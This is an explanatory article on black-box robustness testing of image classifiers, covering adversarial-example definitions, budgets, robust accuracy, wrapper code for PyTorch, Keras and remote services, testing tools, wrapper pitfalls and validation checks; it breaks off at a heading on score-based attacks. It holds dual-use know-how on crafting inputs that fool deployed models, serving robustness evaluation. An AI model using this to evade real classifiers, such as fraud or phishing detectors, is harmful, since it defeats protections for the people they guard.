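# Black-box robustness testing across machine-learning frameworks: the common query interface, the attacks that run through it, and its limits

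## What a black-box robustness test measures

Black-box robustness testing measures how easily small changes to an input make a machine-learning model fail, using only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester sends an input, reads the prediction, alters the input slightly and tries again, looking for a version that the model gets wrong even though a person would see hardly any difference. Each exchange is called a query. Because the tester only needs to send inputs and read predictions, the approach suits models that run on somebody else's server and collections of models from different frameworks (software libraries for building and running models, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and scikit-learn).

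The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces deliberate evasion of learned classifiers to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to papers from 2004 that fooled linear spam filters. Around 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to generate inputs that fool neural networks. They used the model's gradient, which describes how small changes to the input change the model's loss (its numerical measure of error). Most work since then has been on image classifiers, and the standard definitions come from that work.

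### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

For testing purposes a classifier is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns $C$ numbers, one score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c} f(x)_c$$

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ = 3,072 and $C$ = 10. The scores are often probabilities that sum to one. A neural network, a random forest and a web service can all fit the definition because it doesn't involve layers or weights.

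An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered input $x'$ as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original input $x$ satisfies $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Many papers also require that the model classified the original correctly, while some accept any change of prediction. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class.

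The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is the straight-line length of the whole change. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and test code usually divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 in L∞ therefore lets each of the 3,072 values change by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

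Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, far outside the L2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use on the same images. But that L2 budget allows a single value to move by 127 steps, which the L∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its norm and ε, and a figure in one norm does not convert into the other.

The budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, takes its budgets from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the budget. Real attackers don't keep to such limits. NIST describes a case in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used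 simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets on the modest grounds that a model that fails inside one will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too, though a model that passes may still fail under them.

### Robust accuracy and the smallest perturbation

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For $n$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

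$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, which the literature calls clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the RobustBench results for 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. At 8/255 in L∞ their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%, against a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%. The most robust of them reached 75.28%, with 93.6% clean.

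Some papers report an attack success rate instead. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines this rate over only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so its attack success rate is 1 − 75.28/93.6, or about 20%. Subtracting its robust accuracy from 100% would give about 25%. The two measures are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

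The other usual measure drops the fixed budget and asks how far an input has to move before the model errs. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a Python library of attacks, write it as

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta}\, d(x, x+\delta) \ \text{ such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial}, \qquad R = \langle \rho(x) \rangle_x$$

where $d$ is the chosen distance and the angle brackets mean an average over many inputs. A larger $R$ means a more robust model. Some authors prefer the median, which a few very stubborn inputs cannot drag upwards.

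Both measures summarise the same distances. If $\rho(x)$ is set to zero for inputs that the model already gets wrong, robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with $\rho(x) > \varepsilon$. Each summary loses information. Suppose one model errs on every image at a distance of 6/255, and another errs on half its images at 2/255 and on the other half at 10/255. The mean is 6/255 for both, but their robust accuracies differ, and which model scores higher depends on ε: at 4/255 the first has 100% and the second 50%, while at 8/255 the first has zero and the second still has 50%. For this reason Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, which shows the whole distribution.

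Even the full curve gives little information about which inputs are weakest. Jung and Szyller relabelled 1% of a training set, choosing images that already lay near a boundary between classes, and trained a CIFAR-10 model with a standard defence. They then searched for perturbations within 8/255 that would restore the original labels. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the relabelled images that the model had learned, while the conventional attack success rate was 36.82%. The gap shows how much fragility an average can hide, but it does not estimate how ordinary weak inputs behave, because these images were chosen and mislabelled to be fragile.

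Robust accuracy and minimum perturbation both describe the worst case within a budget, which a tester has to search for. Adding random noise and counting errors estimates an average, and is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

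Nobody can compute these worst-case measures exactly for a network of useful size. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings, so there can be up to 10^3780 permitted images. Croce and colleagues note that exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

An attack is a search through that enormous set. It tries some perturbations, usually guided by what the earlier ones did, and then stops. A model that answers correctly on every permitted image also answers correctly on the few that the attack tried, but the reverse does not follow. So the measured robust accuracy can only be equal to the true one or higher:

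$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{measured}}(\varepsilon) \ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}_{\text{true}}(\varepsilon)$$

By the same reasoning, the smallest perturbation that an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest that exists. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is. An adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that input, and if the model is deterministic, anyone can confirm this with one query. A failed attack is inconclusive, because there may be no adversarial example or the search may have missed it.

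*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) recounts that many of the hundreds of published defences failed under stronger attacks, and that 13 defences published after the field had written evaluation guidelines were again reported to be more robust than they were. Black-box tests can also overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues discuss an earlier leaderboard built on RayS, then among the best attacks that see only predicted labels. The leaderboard's robust accuracies tended to be higher than those in the defences' own papers.

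The usual remedy is to run several different attacks and keep the worst result for each input. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, one attack breaks four of them, and another also breaks four, with one image in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they break seven images, and the figure falls to 30%. RobustBench works this way with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each one runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The first three use gradients, and the last needs only queries. Each attack that breaks additional images tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value may still be lower.

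Some quick checks can expose an attack that is completely broken. With an unlimited perturbation budget, any attack should eventually succeed on every input, since it could turn a cat into an actual dog. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, every image can become the same flat grey, so accuracy better than guessing means the attack is faulty (Carlini and colleagues list both checks). *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a further test, which modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist and then runs the original attack on it. An attack that fails to find them is too weak to support a claim about the unmodified model. Even if an attack passes these checks, a better one may exist.

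Certification proves, for a given input, that no perturbation up to some radius changes the prediction, and so gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because this bound is often well below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind.

### Levels of access

The tightness of the bound depends partly on what the tester can see. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) distinguish between access to the predicted label alone, to the output scores, and to the whole model.

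| Access | What the tester can see | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Label only (black-box) | The predicted class | Label-only attacks, which papers also call decision-based or hard-label; transfer from a substitute model |
| Scores (black-box) | A number for every class | All of the above, plus score-based attacks |
| Gradients and weights (white-box) | The model's parameters, internal values and gradients | All of the above, plus gradient-based attacks |

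A single quantity makes the difference concrete. Let $c^\star$ be the class that the model predicts for the original input, and define the margin of an altered input $x'$ as

$$S(x') = \max_{c \ne c^\star} f(x')_c - f(x')_{c^\star}$$

An untargeted attack succeeds when $S$ is above zero. Suppose the model gives a photograph 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", so $S$ = −0.45. A small perturbation shifts the scores to 0.62 and 0.33, and $S$ rises to −0.29. A tester with score access sees that the change helped and can push further in the same direction. A tester with label access sees "cat" both times and learns only that $S$ is still negative. A tester with white-box access can compute the gradient of $S$, which shows how to adjust all 3,072 values at once.

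Transfer attacks do not quite fit this scheme. The tester trains or borrows a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and tries the resulting images on the target, because adversarial examples for one model often fool another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that such attacks need no information from the target model but assume access to its training data. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, still count them as black-box attacks because the tester never looks inside the target. NIST uses the term gray-box for intermediate cases, such as when the tester knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

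A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that is robust to the best possible white-box attack is also robust to every black-box attack under the same budget. A model that is robust to black-box attacks may still be vulnerable to a white-box one. In practice, black-box attacks sometimes outperform white-box attacks, mostly when the model's gradients are useless to the attacker (gradient masking).

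### Why one tool could not test every framework

Early attack research relied mainly on gradients, and the frameworks differ in how a program obtains them. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) shows how two of them compute the value of $wx + b$ and its derivative with respect to $w$. The TensorFlow 1.15 program first declares a graph of operations with a placeholder for $x$ and adds the gradient to the graph. It then opens a session, initialises the variables and runs the graph with a value for $x$. The PyTorch 1.4 program marks $w$ as needing a gradient, computes the result directly, calls `backward()` and reads the derivative from `w.grad`. Both print 3.5 and 1.0. A gradient-based attack may repeat this kind of step hundreds of times per image, so its code uses one framework's conventions throughout.

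TensorFlow 2 later adopted PyTorch's direct style of execution, but differences between the frameworks remained. Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020), in their paper on *EagerPy*, a library that translates between frameworks, explain that TensorFlow still records operations on a "gradient tape" and queries the tape afterwards, while JAX differentiates whole functions. Even trivial operations have different names, such as `sum` in PyTorch and `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow.

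As a result, attack code was tied to a single framework. CleverHans, an early library, was written in TensorFlow (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). The 2017 Foolbox paper reported that code for most known attacks was either unavailable or available for only one framework, and that separate implementations of the same attack differed in many details. These differences matter more than the missing code because, as Papernot and colleagues warn, a good score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poorly implemented. Anyone who tested a PyTorch model with one tool and a TensorFlow model with another was comparing two upper bounds on robustness without knowing how loose either was, and could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the tools.

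An attacker cannot get useful gradients from some models. A decision tree in scikit-learn is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a remote service normally returns only predictions. All of these models return predictions, as a label or a row of scores, so an attack that needs only those can run on any of them once a wrapper (a thin layer of code around the model) converts the inputs and outputs to a common format.

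## A wrapper that makes every model answer the same call

A wrapper turns a classifier into a single function that takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions. For $N$ inputs and $C$ classes, the predictions form an array with $N$ rows and $C$ columns, where each row holds the scores for one input. Batching saves time because a graphics processor handles a hundred images much faster together than one at a time.

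An attack also needs some information that can't be obtained from predictions, so the tester declares it alongside the function. This usually includes the shape of an input, the number of classes and the valid range of each value. The range keeps altered inputs within bounds. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that would raise a pixel from 0.99 to 1.02 has to stop at 1.

### Three models behind one function

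The sketches below share one format. Images arrive as NumPy arrays (NumPy is Python's standard array library) of shape (N, 3, 224, 224), with the colour channels in the order red, green, blue and values from 0 to 1. Every wrapper returns probabilities. Here is one for PyTorch:

```python
import numpy as np
import torch

class TorchModel:
    input_shape, n_classes, bounds = (3, 224, 224), 10, (0.0, 1.0)

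    def __init__(self, net, mean, std):
        self.net = net.eval()                # switch off training behaviour
        self.mean = torch.tensor(mean).view(1, 3, 1, 1)
        self.std = torch.tensor(std).view(1, 3, 1, 1)

    def __call__(self, x):
        t = torch.as_tensor(x, dtype=torch.float32)
        with torch.no_grad():
            logits = self.net((t - self.mean) / self.std)
        return torch.softmax(logits, dim=1).numpy()
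```

Python runs the `__call__` method whenever code uses an object like a function, so `model(x)` returns the predictions. Logits are the raw scores from a network's last layer, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Many image networks need normalised inputs, with a mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by a standard deviation. The wrapper normalises the inputs itself, so an attack only handles ordinary pixel values.

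A TensorFlow network built with Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, needs different preparation. This sketch assumes a ResNet-50, a common image network, that ends in a softmax layer:

```python
from tensorflow.keras.applications.resnet50 import preprocess_input

class KerasModel:
    input_shape, n_classes, bounds = (3, 224, 224), 10, (0.0, 1.0)

    def __init__(self, net):
        self.net = net

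    def __call__(self, x):
        x = np.transpose(x, (0, 2, 3, 1)) * 255.0   # channels last, 0 to 255
        return self.net(preprocess_input(x), training=False).numpy()
```

For a remote model, the same method sends web requests:

```python
import requests

class RemoteModel:
    input_shape, n_classes, bounds = (3, 224, 224), 10, (0.0, 1.0)

    def __init__(self, url, key, classes):
        self.url, self.key, self.classes = url, key, classes

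    def __call__(self, x):
        rows = []
        for image in x:
            pixels = np.rint(image * 255).astype(int).tolist()
            reply = requests.post(self.url, json={"pixels": pixels},
                                  headers={"X-API-Key": self.key}, timeout=30)
            reply.raise_for_status()         # an error is not a prediction
            scores = reply.json()["probabilities"]   # {"cat": 0.70, ...}
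            rows.append([scores[c] for c in self.classes])
        return np.array(rows)
```

Attack code can now call `model(x)` on any of the three. A scikit-learn version would flatten each image into a row of numbers and call the library's `predict_proba` method. The wrapper is also a good place for a query counter and a cache.

The imagined remote service accepts only whole-number pixel values, so the wrapper rounds them, and any change smaller than half a step disappears before it reaches the model. The call to `raise_for_status` stops the program when a request fails. If the wrapper returned a row of zeros instead, the tie would default to the first class, and the attack would record a network fault as an adversarial example.

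### Declaring the format instead of guessing it

Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) describe in *TextAttack* an attempt to spare users from writing wrappers. Their toolkit attacks language models such as sentiment classifiers. At first, users supplied a model and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into numbered pieces). To work out the rest, the toolkit inspected the dataset's format, checked which library's classes the model and tokenizer belonged to, passed in data in different forms and reacted to the errors.

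This worked for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but exceptions followed. Some models from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection, took raw strings and had no tokenizer. Some scikit-learn models took a dataframe, a table with named columns. Morris and colleagues supported both, but new cases kept appearing "with no clear end in sight".

TextAttack uses a wrapper class, rather than guesswork, to call each model. The class has one method, `__call__`, which takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. The rest of the toolkit never accesses the model or tokenizer directly, so details such as batch size stay inside the wrapper. TextAttack includes wrappers for PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and two language libraries, and users with other kinds of models write `__call__` themselves.

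Guessing failed because a model's type does not determine what its inputs should look like. Two scikit-learn classifiers of the same type can need different inputs if one person trained on arrays and another on dataframes. Error messages don't reliably reveal the mistake either. A model that receives a string in place of numbers will probably crash, but an image model that receives pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 normally returns a prediction without an error.

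A wrapper can still reasonably infer some things about a model. ML Wrappers' *Model Wrapping* describes a library that infers the type of model from the shape of its output. A one-dimensional array indicates a regressor (a model that predicts a quantity), and a two-dimensional array indicates a classifier. A two-dimensional array with a single column could come from either, so the library is designed to raise an error and make the user choose.

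The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used open-source attack library, requires the tester to declare the model's properties. Its `BlackBoxClassifier` takes a prediction function, the input shape and the number of classes. The tester can also specify the valid input range and two numbers, one to subtract from the input and one to divide the result by before each prediction. The tester can supply a table of recorded inputs and labels instead of the function. The black-box class does not include ART's gradient methods, which are in a separate component.

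ART's worked example, *ART BlackBox Classifier*, attacks a handwritten-digit model hosted on IBM's Watson Machine Learning service. The prediction function flattens each 28 × 28 image into 784 numbers, sends them to the service and converts the returned digit into a one-hot row. The code declares ten classes and a pixel range of 0 to 255, then runs HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only labels. For a different hosted model, only the prediction function and the declarations would change. The code that loads the images also returns their minimum and maximum values, but the example does not use them and sets the range by hand. If that range did not match the data, the attack would search the wrong values without raising an error.

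Microsoft built Counterfit, a command-line tool for security teams, as another layer on top of ART and TextAttack. It began as a collection of attack scripts, each written for one model, and grew into a tool for testing many systems at once. In Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

Counterfit calls a wrapped model a target. Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* gives the full code of a target for a Keras model that distinguishes pictures of huskies from other pictures. The target declares its data type, input shape and class names. One method loads the model and some sample images, and another returns confidences for "husky" and "not husky". The HopSkipJump attack altered a picture of a plush rabbit until the model classified it as a husky, although the change was large.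 The target calls a model file directly, and querying the model through its web address instead would mainly require rewriting the prediction method.

The declared data type limits which attacks can run. According to the documentation for Microsoft's *Counterfit*, HopSkipJump works on images and tables, so it can attack the bundled digit classifier but not the bundled film-review classifier, which takes text. A common wrapper removes the differences between frameworks but not between kinds of data, because a small change to a sentence has to be defined differently from a small change to an image or a table.

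For hosted models, the wrapper can consist of a few settings. In the commercial toolkit described in Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud*, the tester supplies an address, a request template, the number of classes, where the prediction appears in the reply, and whether the reply contains probabilities or a label. A fraud detector on Azure Container Apps might take `{"features": ...}`, while the same model on Amazon's SageMaker takes `{"instances": ...}`. The tester can use the same attack code for both by changing only the settings.

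| Design | What goes in | What the tester declares | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack wrapper | A list of texts | Nothing beyond the method itself | Scores, text or a dictionary for each input |
| ART `BlackBoxClassifier` | A NumPy array | Input shape, number of classes; optionally range and scaling | One-hot labels |
| Counterfit target | An array or text | Data type, input shape, class names | A row of scores for each input |
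| Dreadnode target | A web request | Address, request template, number of classes, place of the prediction | Probabilities or a label |

### A public standard and what it leaves open

The US Department of Defense has a programme for testing AI systems, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), whose tools come from many developers. MIT's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains that separately developed tools rarely work together, so each combination needs its own conversion code, which is often fragile and poorly documented. The programme addresses this with MAITE, a set of standard interfaces for models, datasets and other parts of a test. The interfaces are Python "protocols", meaning that any object with the right methods and attributes conforms, whatever library it comes from. A type checker can verify this without running the code.

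According to MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025), an image classifier needs only a `__call__` method and a metadata dictionary that contains an identifier. The method takes a sequence of images, each with colour channels as the first dimension, and returns one vector per image with an entry for every class. The arrays may come from NumPy, PyTorch or JAX, and each tool converts them to the type it uses internally.

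MAITE's interface has no gradient method, so a random forest or a remote service can conform to it as easily as a neural network can, but a white-box attack cannot run through the standard interface alone. In Foolbox, by contrast, Rauber and colleagues (2017) required each framework's interface to supply both predictions and gradients.

A type checker can confirm that a model returns an array, but it cannot check what the numbers mean, as MIT acknowledges in a footnote. The gap matters because MIT's overview allows the output to be "probabilities or logits", and uses the same type for the true labels, which are one-hot. A model with three classes could return any of these for the same photograph:

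- logits: [2.1, 0.4, −1.3]
- probabilities: [0.82, 0.15, 0.03]
- a one-hot label: [1, 0, 0]

All three have the right shape and pass the type checker.

The developers of checkmaite, a testing tool built on MAITE, had to decide such details themselves. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite (API) Conventions* specifies that image classifiers return "pseudo-probabilities" for each class. Every model must also have an `index2label` attribute, which gives the class name for each column, and a `model` attribute, which holds the original PyTorch or TensorFlow object. The MAITE model protocol includes neither attribute, so the type checker flags code that uses them, and the conventions include instructions for suppressing this. A tool can use `model` to get gradients, but it then depends on one framework again.

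A tool can conform to MAITE and still depend on a particular framework. JATIC's attack library, HEART, is an extension of ART. The source code of HEART (2024) defines its classifier wrapper as ART's PyTorch wrapper with a MAITE-style `__call__` method added. Users of this wrapper must supply a PyTorch network and a loss function, even for HopSkipJump, which uses no gradients. Other tools can call the wrapped model through the common interface, but the wrapper cannot hold a scikit-learn model.

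### The output decides which attacks can work

Rauber and colleagues point out that a score-based attack needs meaningful numbers, such as probabilities or logits, to estimate a gradient. A wrapper that returns one-hot rows produces an array of the right shape, but each row holds no more information than a label.

In the earlier example of the cat photograph, a small perturbation raised the margin $S$ from −0.45 to −0.29. Those figures assume that the wrapper returns probabilities, and other outputs give different ones:

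| Output | $S$ before | $S$ after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | −1.03 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities | −0.45 | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| One-hot labels | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The one-hot margin stays at −1 until the predicted class flips, then jumps to +1. A score-based attack makes small changes and keeps those that raise $S$. Behind ART's example wrapper, nearly every change would appear to have no effect, so the attack would search without direction and then stop without succeeding. A careless tester could report this failure as robustness. HopSkipJump avoids the problem because it doesn't need the scores.

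A wrapper can create such rows without the tester noticing. If a user declares a model to be a classifier but it has no method for probabilities, the ML Wrappers design turns its labels into "a one-hot vector of probabilities". This is harmless for a tool that only reads the top class, but it severely weakens a score-based attack.

Genuine probabilities can also stay constant when the input changes. Suppose a network's logit for "cat" is 25 above every other. The probability of "cat" is then below 1 by about $10^{-11}$ for each rival class, a difference too small for standard 32-bit numbers, which store exactly 1. A perturbation that cuts the lead from 25 to 20 brings the attack closer to success, but the stored value is still 1. The logits would show the change, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox recommends them over probabilities in its Keras wrapper for this kind of reason, "to ensure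 attack efficiency".

A good contract therefore specifies whether the model returns labels, probabilities or logits. The attack code can then block score-based attacks on models that return only labels, and convert between logits and probabilities when needed.

### Errors that turn the model into a different one

A faulty wrapper usually still returns predictions. The test then measures the robustness of a model that nobody uses.

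PyTorch image models normally expect an array with the channels first, of shape (3, 224, 224), while Keras models normally expect the channels last, as in (224, 224, 3). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox defaults to channels first in its black-box wrapper for neural networks and to channels last in its Keras wrapper. Embrace The Red had trouble with image dimensions in Counterfit, where the default is channels first but the husky model needed channels last.

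Passing an array of the wrong shape often causes an error, but a hasty fix can hide the problem. NumPy's `transpose` moves the channels to the last axis, whereas `reshape` keeps the numbers in the same order and only regroups them. Both return an array of shape (224, 224, 3), but `reshape` scrambles the image.

The other problem is colour order, since some models take blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. The shape is the same either way, so a mismatch raises no error and the model receives pictures with red and blue swapped.

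**Value range.** TensorFlow's `preprocess_input` can prepare the same image in three ways. The "caffe" setting reverses the order of the colour channels and subtracts a mean from each, without rescaling. The "tf" setting scales values to between −1 and 1, and the "torch" setting scales them to between 0 and 1 and then normalises each channel. A red value of 255 becomes about 131 under "caffe", 1 under "tf" and 2.25 under "torch". TensorFlow uses "caffe" for the ResNet model in the sketch above.

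Other networks prepare their inputs internally. The EfficientNet models in Keras expect pixel values from 0 to 255 and include a rescaling layer, so their `preprocess_input` function does nothing. A wrapper that divides by 255 first would feed the network almost black images.

The ResNet version of the function may also overwrite the array it receives. If the attack is still using that array, each overwrite changes the image it is working on. TensorFlow's documentation suggests copying the array first. The Keras sketch avoids the problem because multiplying by 255 creates a new array.

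Declaring the wrong range also distorts the measured distances. Foolbox's original design, by Rauber and colleagues, divides every change by the width of the declared range so that results on different scales are comparable. If the images run from 0 to 1 but the tester declares 0 to 255, a change of 0.1 is reported as 0.0004, and the model appears to fail under changes 255 times smaller than the real ones.

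**Normalisation outside the wrapper.** The standard constants for many PyTorch image models are means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Suppose the tester normalises the images first and then runs an attack with a budget of ε = 8/255 on the normalised values. For the red channel, a normalised value is $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, so a change in $z$ corresponds to a smaller change in the real pixel value $x$:

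$$\Delta x = \sigma\,\Delta z = 0.229 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx \frac{1.8}{255}$$

The attack can move each red value by fewer than 2 steps out of 255, although the reported budget will be 8. The attack uses less than a quarter of that budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. To allow the full 8 steps, the budget on normalised values would have to be about 35/255 for red and slightly different for the other two channels.

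Leaving the declared range at 0 to 1 causes a further error. Normalised red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 forces the picture's original red values into the range 0.485 to 0.714, which changes most pictures by far more than the budget allows. Putting the normalisation inside the wrapper, as the PyTorch sketch does, prevents both errors.

Different programs turn the same image file into slightly different numbers. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, reports lower accuracy when the program that decodes JPEG files differs from the one used in training. Resizing also causes mismatches, because each implementation estimates the new pixels differently. Colour conversion can cause them too, because many hardware decoders use a format that separates brightness from colour, while most networks train on red, green and blue.

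Even a single library can have two versions of the same operation. In an older release, PyTorch's *Resize* smoothed images from PIL, a Python image library, before shrinking them, but did not smooth images stored in PyTorch's own arrays. PyTorch's developers warned that this could change a network's performance significantly and advised using the same type of input to train and serve a model. In the forum thread *Resize is not consistent with the new torchvision `read_image`*, a user who had switched from PIL images to PyTorch's arrays found that the new images were visibly coarser and that a model trained on the old ones gave strange results.

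Where resizing happens also changes what the budget means. A colour photograph of 448 × 448 pixels has 602,112 values, and after resizing to 224 × 224 it has 150,528. An attack applied before resizing can alter every value in the file, while one applied afterwards alters an intermediate array that no outside user can send to the service directly. Both tests can be useful, but their results are not comparable.

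Some layers behave differently in training mode. Dropout, for example, switches off random units, which helps a network learn but makes its predictions vary from call to call. Suppose dropout makes the model misclassify a borderline image 5% of the time. If an attack sends that image 100 times unchanged, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The attack will then report a success that its perturbation didn't cause.

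Batch normalisation, another common layer, rescales the network's internal values by their mean and spread. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, so an image's scores depend on the other images in the batch. PyTorch's version also updates its stored averages on every call in this mode, so the queries gradually change the model. Calling `eval()` in PyTorch, or passing `training=False` in Keras, turns off both effects. In HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*, the line that calls `eval()` is commented out, which is safe only if the wrapper sets the mode itself.

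The output columns must be in the same order as the list of class names. *Models*, the guide to the wrapper in Giskard, another testing library, states this requirement and adds one for two-class models. These may return a single probability, which must be for the second class in the list.

The husky model returns one number, its confidence that the picture shows a husky, and its class list is "husky", "not husky". For the plush rabbit it returned 0.02, which the Counterfit target correctly expands to 0.02 for "husky" and 0.98 for "not husky". Under Giskard's rule, the same number and class list would mean a 2% chance of "not husky", so the rabbit would be misclassified as a husky before any attack began.

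The prediction method in the target from Embrace The Red uses only `x[0]`, the first image in the batch. This works for an attack that sends one image at a time, but an attack that sends fifty gets back only one row of scores. The mismatch may cause an error, or NumPy may repeat the row for all fifty images, silently giving each one the first image's scores.

Small numerical differences are unavoidable even in a correct wrapper. PyTorch does not guarantee that an operation on a batch gives the same bits as the same operation on one item, because the underlying math libraries may do the arithmetic differently. These differences usually don't matter, but label-only attacks tend to finish very close to the boundary between two classes, where a difference in the seventh digit can change the label.

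### Checks before the first attack

Most of these errors show up in simple tests that need at most a few thousand queries. The tolerance of $10^{-5}$ below suits probabilities computed in 32-bit arithmetic on one machine. Different hardware may need a looser tolerance, and if a remote service rounds its scores to two decimals, the tolerance cannot be tighter than that rounding.

| Check | Procedure | Pass criterion |
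|---|---|---|
| Agreement with native predictions | Run 1,000 image files through the model's original code and through the wrapper | Same label for every file, scores within $10^{-5}$ |
| Clean accuracy | Run a labelled test set through both | Same number of correct answers |
| Repeatability | Send the same batch ten times | Same labels, scores within $10^{-5}$ |
| Batch invariance | Send each image alone, then at different positions among different images | Same labels, scores within $10^{-5}$ |
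| Output form | Inspect the returned array | $N$ rows and $C$ columns; probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1; declared scores are not all 0 or 1 |
| Untouched input | Copy the batch before the call and compare it afterwards | No value has changed |
| Budget and final label | Save each adversarial image in the format the model accepts, reload it and query it alone | Change no larger than ε in original units, and about equal to ε if the attack always uses its full budget; label still wrong |

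The first comparison has to start from the original files, because if the tester prepares the images once and gives the same arrays to both versions, a mistake in decoding or resizing affects both equally and goes unnoticed. Labels may occasionally differ when a model's top two scores are almost tied, which the tester can confirm by checking the scores.

Clean accuracy is a weaker check than comparing scores. For example, only the score comparison catches the error of applying softmax twice. The second softmax does not change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same, and the rows still sum to 1. But with ten classes, it shrinks a probability of 1 to 0.23, which distorts the scores that a score-based attack measures.

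For a remote model, the tester may have no original code to run. The owner can sometimes supply predictions for a set of files. Otherwise the tester has to compare clean accuracy with a published figure, which is less reliable. If a model is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on 1,000 fresh images will vary by about 2 percentage points either way by chance, enough to hide a small mistake in resizing.

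A model that is random by design will fail the repeatability check even if the wrapper is correct. For such a model, the tester should record how often each label occurs over repeated queries and count an attack as successful only if the wrong label appears clearly more often than it did for the original image.

The last check can only be done after an attack has run. It can expose a budget applied to normalised values, which the earlier checks miss because the model's predictions are all correct. This error makes the changes too small, so confirming that they stay within ε doesn't detect it. The warning sign is an attack that should change some pixel values by the full 8 levels allowed but never changes any by more than about 2. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation may correctly stop short of ε, so for that kind of attack the tester has to confirm in the code that the budget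 applies to the original pixel values. Saving the image also reveals perturbations that vanish when pixel values are converted to whole numbers.

Querying the model again with the final image guards against overlooking a failed attack. In HEART's example, HopSkipJump found no starting point for seven of ten images and returned those seven unchanged, in the same array as the altered images. Apart from a printed message, only a new query or a comparison with the originals would show which images had changed.

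## Attacks that use the model's scores

A score-based attack sends altered images through the wrapper and uses the returned scores to choose the next alteration. The goal is to raise the margin $S$ above zero while keeping the changes within the perturbation budget, where $S$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. The tester cannot compute the gradient of $S$, so the attack has to estimate it from queries, use the gradient of a similar model, or search without a gradient.

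### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

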